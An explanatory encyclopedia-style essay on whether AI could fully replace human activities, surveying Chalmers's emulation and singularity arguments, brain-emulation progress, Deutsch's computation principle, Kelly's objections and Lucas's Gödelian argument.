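# Whether artificial intelligence will fully replace human activities

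## What full replacement would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people use their minds for, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or holding a conversation. Researchers and philosophers have long argued over whether such machines will take over everything that humans do. Their arguments draw on philosophy, engineering, biology and economics, and they often misunderstand each other because they are discussing different claims.

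A human activity is anything people do, paid or unpaid, mental or physical, from proving theorems to raising children. Full replacement is the state in which machines actually do every one of these activities in people's place. The usual route to predicting it runs through four claims:

1. Possibility: a machine could in principle do every human activity. "In principle" means that logic and the laws of nature allow it, whatever it costs and whether or not anyone can build it.
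2. Construction: humans, or machines that humans build, can make such a machine.
3. Superiority: the machine would do each activity better than the best humans, by the standard that applies to that activity.
4. Replacement: machines would then in fact do these things in people's place.

A person can stop agreeing at any point on this list. A hospital nurse, for example, inserts drips, lifts patients, notices that someone has turned grey and talks to the family afterwards. Anyone who thinks of a nurse as a physical system can grant that some other physical system might do all of that, and still doubt that engineers will ever build one, because knowing that something can exist is different from knowing how to make it. If they did build one, it might match a competent nurse but never the best. Even if it outdid the best, patients might still ask for a human being, or the law might require one.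 In mathematics, some people reject even the possibility of a machine equal to humans. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof that humans are more sophisticated than any machine.

Not every item on the list depends on the one before it, though. A system has to be possible before anyone can build it, but it doesn't have to be better than people to replace them. Telephone menus took over much of the receptionist's work because they were cheap, though few callers would say they did it better.

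In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes between what intelligent systems are able to do and what they actually do. He concludes that machines far more intelligent than humans will exist "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a general decision that such machines are a bad idea, or an enforced ban. Chalmers doesn't count everything that might prevent the outcome as a defeater, because the argument would then amount to little more than "it will happen unless it doesn't". His conclusion is therefore about capacity. Even if it is right, it covers only whether the machines will exist, not whether they will replace people in activities such as nursing.

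### Which activities count

Most published measures are narrower than "anything people do". In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed a practical one. He suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". A program passes if it can perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform, and the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the proposal at length and reproduces his sample of jobs, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those, and he answered by asking what else they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

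He later relaxed the test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) notes that he now required only that machines be able to do the jobs, whether or not anyone automates them. He made the change partly because he expected many of today's jobs to disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. Passing the employment test therefore would not amount to full replacement, since machines could pass it while everyone still went to work.

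It also leaves out whatever people do without pay. David Dorsey, writing for the OECD, mentions the "activities of daily living", such as grocery shopping and getting dressed, that the US Social Security Administration uses in judging whether a person with a disability can work. Dressing is paid work when a home health aide does it for someone else, but most people dress themselves. Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) opens with the novelist Robert Heinlein's list of what a human being should be able to do, which mixes paid and unpaid activities such as balancing accounts, changing a diaper, setting a bone and comforting the dying.

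Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a machine with abilities at least as broad as a person's, draw the boundary in still other places. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) collects some twenty definitions of AGI and related ideas and argues that the shared term gives a false impression of agreement. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, speaks of systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Human-level AI can similarly be defined as a system that matches human performance in virtually all domains. Each qualifier excludes some activities. "Economically valuable" excludes unpaid activities, "cognitive" can exclude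 physical work such as that of a roofer's helper, and "most" or "virtually all" leaves a remainder of unknown size. That remainder hardly matters for most purposes, but a claim of full replacement is false if even one activity stays with people.

These definitions are most likely to leave out physical work. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, seems to exclude things like walking when he describes AGI as able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. They also object to OpenAI's definition because any test of it would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks. Full replacement has the same problem. People invent new things to do, so machines that had taken over every activity of one decade would still have to take over the new activities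 of the next.

A machine can take over a task without taking over the whole job. *The Turing Trap* (2022) gives the example of a radiologist. A machine might read mammograms better than she does, but the occupational database O*NET lists twenty-six other tasks in her job, including comforting a concerned patient and coordinating a care plan with other doctors. Researchers' forecasts also differ depending on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers. The two questions should mean nearly the same thing, yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and her co-authors do not know why. One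 of their guesses is that respondents to the question about occupations predicted when machines would be adopted, not when they would be capable of the work, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility.

New technology often transforms the whole process of doing an activity, as the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* points out, so a machine's score on tests of human ability may be irrelevant to how far it replaces people. A dishwasher, for example, cleans dishes without scrubbing them as a person would. If the new process serves the old purpose with no person in it, machines have still replaced people.

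### Work defined by who does it

Some activities are by definition done by humans. A machine-knitted jumper, for example, is not hand-knitted, even if it is an exact copy of one that is. If such activities counted, the claim that full replacement is possible would be false by definition, regardless of what brains or computers can do. It is therefore sensible to restrict the claim to work that is not defined as done by a human.

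The in-principle argument needs this restriction because it compares products. If a machine reproduces everything about a mathematician that affects what she writes down, then it produces proofs, since a proof still counts as one whoever or whatever wrote it. That last step works only for products that aren't defined partly by who or what made them.

Grace and colleagues used a looser version in their survey. They told respondents to ignore aspects of a task for which being human is "intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. Jury service is hard to classify. A legislature could allow machines on juries, whereas it could not make machine knitting handmade, but people could still dispute whether a machine's verdict was the judgment of one's peers. Comforting a patient is just as hard to classify, because it depends on the aim. A machine may well be able to calm the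 patient, but it cannot meet the aim of having another human being care how the patient feels.

The restriction makes the possibility claim defensible by narrowing it, but full replacement still covers everything people do, including making jumpers by hand. Even if machines could do all the work that isn't human by definition, it wouldn't follow that they will replace all human activity. That also depends on what people will want from each other, which the theory of computation doesn't cover.

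### Algorithms, Turing machines and learned programs

An algorithm is a finite list of unambiguous steps that anyone can follow without understanding what they are for. Long multiplication is an example. Multiplying 317 by 913 means taking 317 three times (951), ten times (3,170) and nine hundred times (285,300), then adding the results to get 289,421.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing used an imaginary machine, now called a Turing machine, to define what it means to follow such steps. It has a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares that each hold one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. A finite table of rules tells the machine what to do for each combination of the symbol under the head and the machine's current internal state: write a symbol, move one square left or right, change state, or stop. It is generally agreed that anything a step-by-step procedure can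 compute can be computed by some Turing machine. Turing also proved that one such machine can imitate any other if given a description of it on its tape, which is why a single laptop can run both a chess program and a payroll. The model ignores limits on time and memory, so a task that a Turing machine can do may still be impractical on a real computer. Some well-defined tasks are impossible for any Turing machine, and the standard example is determining, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

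Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. If it is true, the work of a nurse or a mathematician is already done by a physical system, so being made of matter does not in itself prevent a machine from doing it. But for a digital computer to do the same work, a Turing machine must also be able to imitate the brain's processes, and some people who regard the brain as a physical system deny that it can.

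For most of computing's history, programmers wrote the rules themselves. Machine learning instead produces a program by adjusting its parameters on data or feedback. In the most common form, the builder starts with a large formula full of adjustable numbers, feeds in an example, and compares the output with the desired one. The builder then works out which small change to each number would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. The result is still an algorithm that a Turing machine could run, but nobody had to know the rules beforehand, and often nobody can work them out afterwards. In 2010 Chalmers already doubted that direct programming, in which people write the program from scratch, would be the successful route to human-level machines, and he considered machine learning one of the possible routes. The difference matters mostly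 for how machines are built, because a builder who cannot state how people recognise a face may still be able to build something that recognises faces.

The computing all this takes can be measured in FLOP or FLOPS. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, and a FLOP count gives a total. FLOPS means floating-point operations per second. A computer that runs at 10^15 FLOPS for a day (86,400 seconds) performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The natural measure is a total for training a system once and a rate for running it at the speed of a person.

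### Levels of machine ability, and how general humans are

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He measures intelligence only by behaviour, meaning a system's physical outputs, so these levels can be applied without first settling whether a machine is conscious or really understands anything. He also counts people with computing implants in their brains as artificial, if they are intelligent enough. Some of the machines that outdo humans might therefore be humans with implants, which makes it unclear whether humans would have been replaced.

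His lowest level falls well short of full replacement because an average human cannot remove an appendix or repair a small engine. MIRI imagined turning Nilsson's proposal into a set of vocational exams, one per job, and acknowledged that probably no single person could pass a long list of them. People can pass them all collectively because they learn different trades. Machines would have to match that full range of trades, but could do so with many specialised systems instead of one.

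The levels also assume that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum rejected that assumption in 1976. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues summarise him, intelligence means nothing without a frame of reference, and the question of whether machines may surpass people in general intelligence is "ill-framed and therefore sterile". Chalmers takes the worry seriously and restates his argument in terms of particular capacities. He grants that a machine's gains in one capacity need not bring gains in another. For example, the capacity to calculate may rise with intelligence while wisdom does not. Judging superiority activity by activity avoids the single scale, but it needs a standard for each activity. Chess has a standard, but people disagree about the standard for raising children. Until they agree, nobody can say whether a machine does it better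 than the best parents.

Human ability is also an odd benchmark because, Yampolskiy argues, humans are not general intelligences, so human-level AI and AGI are different things. He defines an agent as general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Programs have learned to estimate a speaker's face from a voice recording and to tell from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes, and he holds that no unaided person could learn to do either. He also borrows a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them in infancy and reconnected them in a random but fixed order, all the information would still arrive. But LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring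 fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. Nobody has done this to a child, so the example rests on what is known about the wiring. Yampolskiy concludes only that humans are not general if such tasks really are impossible for every human.

Hassabis and Elon Musk argue that the brain is general in the Turing machine sense, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have finite time, memory and attention, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The disagreement is largely about whether to take those limits into account. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any algorithm by hand. But replacement concerns what people actually do, so the limits matter here.

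On that reading, how hard it is to build a machine that outperforms people varies widely by activity. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that it is not especially hard to write a program that plays chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest player ever. Engineers have had much more trouble with walking, which evolution had far longer to refine. Full replacement also requires less than generality in Yampolskiy's sense. A machine that infers smoking habits from a retina, for example, has not taken over anything people were doing. Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method works best on every possible problem, to argue against machines that can do literally anything. The theorem does not rule out machines that do what people do, since human brains already do those things with limited energy and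 in short lifetimes.

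## The argument that machines can do whatever brains do

Even if the brain is a physical system, it does not follow that a computer could do its work. One popular argument that it could is based on a hypothetical computer that simulates a person's brain closely enough to produce the same work.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a simple version of the argument in *The Mind's I* (1981), an anthology he edited with Douglas Hofstadter. Suppose a computer simulates a good mathematician and prints the proofs she would have written. A representation of a valid proof is itself a valid proof, which other mathematicians could check and build on, whereas a simulated storm leaves everyone dry. Dennett contrasted abstract products, such as proofs and songs, with material ones, such as milk, and asked which kind the mind produces. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that the editors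 often hinted at their thesis through rhetorical questions like this one, to which the reader was supposed to answer "song".

Whether a machine can replace a person depends on the work it can do, so the question can be answered without deciding whether machines have minds. The philosopher John Searle denied that a simulated mathematician would understand mathematics, but accepted that it could do in practice what mathematicians do. The same reasoning applies to a historian who works from a digitised library, or a translator who emails the finished text to a client.

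The brain's part in manual work such as roofing is to control the body, and Dennett counted control as an abstract product rather than a physical one like milk. A roofer's brain takes in signals from the eyes and skin and sends signals to the muscles. A simulated roofer doesn't nail down any shingles, but a computer that produced suitable signals in response to cameras and touch sensors could direct a robot's arms in the same way. Engineers would still have to build the arms, though for many manual tasks the control is the harder part.

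### Predicting a brain from its parts

Dennett's example shows what a simulated worker could do if one existed. To show that one could exist, the argument needs a premise about physics called bottom-up predictability. According to this premise, someone who knew the initial state of any physical system's smallest parts, and the basic laws those parts obey, could in principle predict what the whole system would do. If the laws involve chance, the prediction would give probabilities.

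Interactionist dualists believe that something non-physical, such as a soul, acts on the body, so they have to reject the claim that the physical parts alone determine what a person does. Descartes thought the soul acted through the pineal gland, and in the 1990s the neuroscientist John Eccles proposed non-physical units of mind that he called psychons.

C. D. Broad rejected the premise without appealing to souls. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), he suggested that some laws might apply to parts only when those parts form a particular kind of whole. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms in water might then behave in ways that nobody could predict from the laws that govern atoms elsewhere. Within a few years, physicists began to explain chemical bonds with quantum mechanics, which applies to all atoms. Their calculations have since become much more accurate, which counts against Broad's view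 of chemistry. Nobody has enough computing power to run the same check on a whole cell, let alone a brain. Most neuroscientists take the premise for granted, but for brains it is still an extrapolation.

Other philosophers who resist reducing the mind to physics can accept the premise. Some dualists think consciousness is non-physical but has no effect on the body, in which case the physical parts still determine what the body does. Hilary Putnam argued that quantum mechanics does not explain why a square peg won't go through a round hole, even if someone could deduce from it that the peg never will. His point is about explanation, but a simulation only has to predict what will happen.

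### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers turns these ideas into a forecast. His argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine. To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.
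3. If people emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be such AI before long.

By "before long", Chalmers means within centuries. He supports the claim that the brain is a machine by pointing out that every other organ appears to be one. The claim that emulating a brain would produce AI is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour and an emulation reproduces the brain's behaviour.

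Chalmers derives the remaining premise, that people have the capacity to emulate the brain, from two claims: that people can simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like, and that simulating a machine's microphysical processes closely enough emulates the machine. Even if both are true, they show only that an emulation is possible in principle. To argue that people will build one within centuries, he relies on the general progress of science. In a later reply to critics, he guessed that by 2100 scientists will be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and one more after that for the body and its surroundings, but admitted that these estimates "are not science".

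Chalmers's critics reject different premises of his argument. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, sorts the commentaries in a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argues both that the brain is non-computational and that nobody will emulate it. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist, also seems to reject both premises, because he thinks the brain is inseparable from its immediate environment. Arkady Plotnitsky, a philosopher and cultural theorist, denies that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely.

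Chalmers answers Heylighen that builders can put the emulated brain in a robot body, or simulate its physical and cultural surroundings as well. That would take more computing but would not change the argument. This is a fair answer about whether such a machine is possible, but it makes building one a considerably bigger job. For instance, a simulated child would need other people to grow up with.

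Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue from Gödel's theorem that the brain does something no algorithm can. Penrose believes that the brain exploits non-algorithmic quantum processes. Chalmers adds that, if so, engineers might build an artificial system that exploits them too. This reply keeps the claim that some machine could do what the brain does, but gives up the claim that an ordinary computer could.

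### Whether a computer can simulate any physical system

The claim about ordinary computers rests partly on mathematics and partly on conjecture. Besides Turing's proof that one machine can imitate all the others, mathematicians have proved that several very different definitions of computation, including one by Alonzo Church, define the same functions. The Church-Turing thesis adds that these definitions cover everything one would naturally regard as computable. Nobody can prove this in the ordinary way, because "naturally" has no mathematical definition. The thesis is about calculation, so it doesn't imply that a computer can simulate a storm or a brain.

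In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed the stronger principle that the argument depends on, now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It holds that a universal computing machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system", a class that has to include any object people can experiment on. A machine works by finite means if only a finite part of it changes at each step, the change depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the change can be written down in finite form. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could tell the computer from the original, even statistically.

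Deutsch showed that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate every finite physical system if the world obeys classical physics. In classical physics, a particle's position can take any value along a continuous line. The possible finite inputs on a tape can be put in a numbered list, but no numbered list contains every point on a line. A Turing machine can therefore only approximate a classical system. Deutsch then described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knows, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It computes the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers as a Turing machine does.

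Deutsch presents the principle as an empirical claim about nature, comparable to the conservation of energy. No experiment could refute it directly, since there are infinitely many programs and nobody could check that all of them fail to simulate some object, but a well-tested physical theory that contradicted it would refute it. He sees nothing inconsistent in a theory that allows a device to solve problems no Turing machine can. The conclusion that a computer could simulate a brain therefore depends on a principle that fits known physics but is unproven. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith dispute this step, denying that mathematics can model systems like the brain well enough.

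The argument doesn't require perfect simulation, however, because brains are noisy. By one estimate, a neuron conveys about 3 to 7 bits with each electrical impulse, enough to distinguish 8 to 128 values, so infinitely fine detail probably makes no difference to what a person can do. Small errors would presumably make the simulated mathematician drift away from the real one, as a weather forecast drifts away from the weather, but she would still prove theorems, though perhaps different ones.

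The argument doesn't establish how much a simulation would cost, how long it would take or who could build it. Simulating every particle in a brain is a thought experiment and will probably never be practical. The technology writer Kevin Kelly pointed out in 2017 that delays can be fatal. A simulated nurse that took a year to notice that a patient had stopped breathing could not save the patient.

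### What it would cost to copy a brain in another material

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), shifts the question from what is possible to what is feasible. She calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that people can feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material and that is detailed enough to account for everything the system is known to do. Digital computers meet both conditions, since an engineer could rebuild one from a different class of components and it would still do the same sums, though less efficiently. Chirimuuta argues that brains are not practically medium independent.

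She illustrates why with a person signalling by moving a forearm. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm sends one bit, but if every angle counts, it can send far more, limited by how well the receiver can tell angles apart. The richer code depends on how that arm moves, so it is hard to transfer to something like a lamp. Digital machines use the simpler code, and their designers also use energy to keep the other physical properties from interfering, which is why computers have fans.

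Chirimuuta argues that because brain tissue uses a lot of energy, natural selection favoured brains that used whatever physical properties of cells could carry information. Much of the signalling in a brain consists of local chemical reactions, which use little energy, while electrical impulses are reserved for fast messages over longer distances. A digital model of the brain that leaves out the chemistry is easy to run but loses abilities, while one that includes it takes too much computing to scale up even to a single circuit. She concludes that human-like AGI on digital hardware is not feasible. By "human-like" she means a system that gets the whole suite of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's own processes.

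Chirimuuta cites figures showing that a brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts, nearly 120,000 times as much. But the cluster isn't doing a brain's work, so the ratio doesn't measure how much energy copying a brain would take. She doesn't estimate that amount but says someone should, to find out whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or something on a cosmic scale. She also cites a study in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one, so it is still unclear how much of the brain's chemistry a copy would need. The pressure to save energy that shaped brains also applies less to a company that can buy the output of a power station.

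A different reply is that a machine doesn't have to copy the brain. Kelly points out that aeroplanes fly with fixed wings and propellers, although their inventors began by looking at flapping wings. Chalmers likewise expects that machine learning could reach human-level ability in a way quite unlike the brain's. Chirimuuta allows that artificial neural networks, the layered formulas behind most current machine learning, may already have an "alien" form of information processing that people might want to call intelligence. Such processing is enough when only the result matters, as with a proof or a clean ward.

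This reply gives up the attraction of emulation, though, which was that it covered every ability at once, because a good enough copy of a brain can do whatever the brain can do. The fact that brains can do something doesn't guarantee that a machine built on other principles can, so its builders have to show that it works for each activity.

### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) sets a stricter standard for emulation than Chalmers does. It counts a model as an emulation only if it produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that matches only the outputs is a simulation. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood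 memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

The example is also relevant to machines that don't copy brains, because a machine that imitates the record of someone's work may fail in situations the record doesn't cover. How much that matters depends on the job. Running a payroll, for example, doesn't require the clerk's childhood memories.

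To emulate a brain, researchers have to record its activity while the animal is alive, map its wiring after death, and then build a model that fits both. Zanichelli and colleagues describe very uneven progress across five animals. The neuron counts below are commonly cited estimates.

| Animal | Neurons | Progress by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete wiring diagram; models with simulated bodies reproduce specific behaviours |
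| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Near-complete recording of brain activity with calcium imaging; whole brains scanned at the level of synapses, with correction of the wiring diagrams under way |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Several complete wiring diagrams; whole-brain models reproduce known circuit dynamics |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Recordings from about a million neurons in the cortex; no complete wiring diagram |
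| Human | about 86 billion | Simulations approaching this number of neurons, with simplified biology; no complete wiring diagram |

The simulation in the last row has nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but that does not make it an emulation of a person, which would also need the right wiring and the right behaviour in each cell. Calcium imaging follows a slow chemical trace of activity, and no method has yet recorded individual impulses from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody knows which biological details a faithful copy needs, and most models still leave out the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond to each other. They consider validated emulations of even the small animals a future goal.

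Researchers published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nearly forty years later they could reproduce only some of what its 302 neurons do. Wiring alone doesn't show how strongly one cell affects another, and very few datasets combine structure and activity from the same individual.

But mapping has become much cheaper. The cost per reconstructed neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm diagram to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, a mouse brain would still cost around $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace because they are larger and more intricately shaped. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so progress may be slow partly because so little effort has gone into it. The record is consistent with Chalmers's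 allowance of centuries, but it gives no reason to expect an emulated office worker soon.

### From equal to better

Chalmers concedes that emulation alone would not take a machine from matching people to surpassing them, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. He makes the same point about having children, which also produces human-level intelligence, since parents can't make their babies geniuses by getting better at reproduction.

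An emulation would still have advantages over the original brain. If it ran a hundred times faster, it would do a year's thinking in less than four days. Its owner could also copy it. Training a second surgeon takes years, whereas a second copy of a program is ready as soon as the file has transferred and there is hardware to run it. Computers can also store far more than anyone remembers. Kelly, who does not believe in superhuman AI, gives the example of a search engine that holds every word on six billion web pages.

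Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence. Whether being faster makes a machine superior depends on the activity, since a simultaneous interpreter has to be fast but the time taken to write a proof doesn't affect its validity. Thinking faster also helps little when an activity depends on slow physical processes, as when a nurse waits for a wound to heal. Kelly's examples are experiments on living cells, which take days or years however clever the biologist is, and particle physics, where thinking can't replace building a collider.

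Chalmers argues that human-level AI, if it arrives, will come from an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He argues that people will be able to extend the method soon afterwards, and that doing so will yield AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

Given Chalmers's definition, the last two steps are automatic, so the argument depends on whether the method that first reaches human level will be extendible. Chalmers thinks it will be, because nearly every program ever written could be improved, and because the builders of a learning system can refine the learning algorithm or run it for longer. If emulation reaches human level first, he expects the emulated brains to help find an extendible method. The AI researcher Drew McDermott replied, as Awret reports, that breakthroughs in hardware design come unpredictably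 and in jumps, so nobody can count on the next one. Chalmers answers that this step requires only a small improvement, enough to surpass the best humans, not endless improvement.

That answer works unless human ability is at or near the limit of what is possible. Kelly asks for evidence that it isn't. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached that limit, and calculators support him in the case of arithmetic. Kelly's observation that physical quantities have limits doesn't help much here, because a limit can be far above human ability, as the speed of light is far above the speed of both runners and the cars that outrun them.

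The best humans may still be close to the limit of some abilities. A perfect game of noughts and crosses ends in a draw, and no machine will play it better than a careful child. A machine could still take over such activities, even though it could not outperform the best humans. Chalmers needs a further assumption about machines that design better machines to get from AI+ to far greater intelligence, but outdoing the best humans does not depend on it.

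### Whether gains in one ability cost another

Kelly's main objection is that "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning. He asks how one would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but it is unimpressive in other ways. Kelly thinks minds differ along many dimensions, and that designers always face trade-offs between these dimensions. He concludes that a machine built to do everything would do each thing worse than a specialist, and that no single entity will do everything better than people do.

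The same objection has an evolutionary version. One can describe an animal that swims better than a tuna, digs better than a mole and flies better than a swift, but no such animal could exist, because a body suited to one of these activities is wrong for the others. By analogy, whatever makes a brain or program better at some problems makes it worse at others. Specialists would then always beat generalists, and no mind could be best at everything.

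Trade-offs between abilities are real, but they apply only to a design that already makes full use of its resources. A bad car can be both slower and less fuel-efficient than a good one. The human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on 17 watts, and a machine without those limits might improve in several abilities at once before it had to trade one for another. Software also avoids some of the trade-offs that bodies face. A phone can hold a chess program and a dictionary without either getting worse, since it can load whichever its owner wants. Since Kelly wrote, single language models have learned to translate, write programs and answer legal questions, which is hard to reconcile with his expectation that a general system will do many things only tolerably.

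Even if Kelly is right that no single machine will surpass people at everything, specialised machines could together replace people. He says that machines as a class beat individual humans at physical feats such as running speed and lifting, although no one machine beats an average person at everything. But something would have to coordinate these machines, and because coordination is also a human activity, a machine would have to be good at that too.

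His complaint about the single scale weakens any argument that goes straight from "more intelligent" to "better at every activity". Chalmers's restatement avoids this problem by using two particular capacities, G and H. G is a capacity that helps in making systems with more of it, such as programming ability. H is a capacity that people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. The argument assumes that people can create a system with more G than they have, that every gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with G, and that a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H. It follows that both capacities will rise far beyond human levels unless something prevents this.

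The gains compound like interest. If the first such system has δ times the human level of G, where δ is greater than 1, its successor has at least δ² times the human level, and the nth system at least δⁿ times. With a gain of 10% per generation (δ = 1.1), it takes 49 generations to reach a hundredfold increase. This result depends on gains staying proportionate, because if they halved each time, G would soon level off.

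The link between G and H matters just as much for the replacement of human activities. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would rise with G than that the capacity to be happy would. He adds that the link can be indirect, because a brilliant designer of minds could be good at designing happy ones without being happy itself. Similarly, a system that excels at programming might be useless at calming a frightened patient but still be able to build another machine that does it well.

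That makes the link easier to believe, but someone still has to establish it for each activity. It is fairly easy to believe for proving theorems, where programs can already check proofs, but harder for raising children, because people disagree about what raising them well means and more programming ability wouldn't settle that.

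## Arguments that human abilities cannot be programmed

The emulation argument covers every human ability, so finding one that no program could have would refute it. Philosophers and scientists have proposed mathematical insight, everyday skill, and the ability to handle situations that nobody has faced before as candidates.

### Gödel's theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all specified so exactly that a computer could check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems about consistent formal systems that can do basic arithmetic with whole numbers. The first is that every such system is incomplete, meaning there are statements of arithmetic it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

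To prove the first theorem, Gödel encoded statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also be about proofs. For any such system F, he could then construct a statement G that means, in effect, "F does not prove G". If F did prove G, F would also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

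The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that adding G to F as a new axiom produces a larger system that trivially proves G. But the larger system has an unprovable statement of its own, and so does every system produced by repeating this step.

### Lucas's argument that minds are not machines

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (1961) applied Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to machines. A machine has a finite number of parts and types of operation, so someone could write its operations down as the rules of a formal system. The statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of that system. If the machine is consistent, it cannot produce its own Gödel statement as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the statement is true. Lucas concluded that every machine fails at something a mind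 can do, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

He considered whether an engineer could repair the machine by adding the missing statement, or by programming it to keep generating and accepting such statements. Either change produces a different machine with a new Gödel statement. Choosing at random among valid steps doesn't help, because they are all still steps of the formal system.

Turing objected in 1950 that a person can beat only one machine at a time. Lucas accepted that another machine could supply the statement the first one missed, and he admitted that the question a machine fails on is rather trivial. He was asking only whether any single machine could do everything a mind can. Turing's objection matters more than Lucas allowed when the question is whether machines could replace mathematicians, because people will only ever prove a finite number of theorems, and Gödel's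 results don't stop one consistent machine from proving all of them. Lucas himself thought that engineers could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, but not one that simulates every piece.

### Whether anyone can know that the machine is consistent

The argument also fails to show that people can know F is consistent, which they must know to assert G. Gödel showed only that G is true if F is consistent, and Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a machine can prove this conditional as well as a person can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail, and the standard objection, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that people cannot always see whether a system is consistent.

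People can be fairly confident that a short list of textbook axioms is consistent. But a formal system that captured all of someone's mathematical reasoning might be as complex as the brain, and Chalmers sees no reason to think anyone could determine whether it was consistent. Experts have misjudged much simpler systems. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that Gödel's results would not apply to a system Church had devised. Two other logicians, Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, later proved that Church's system was inconsistent.

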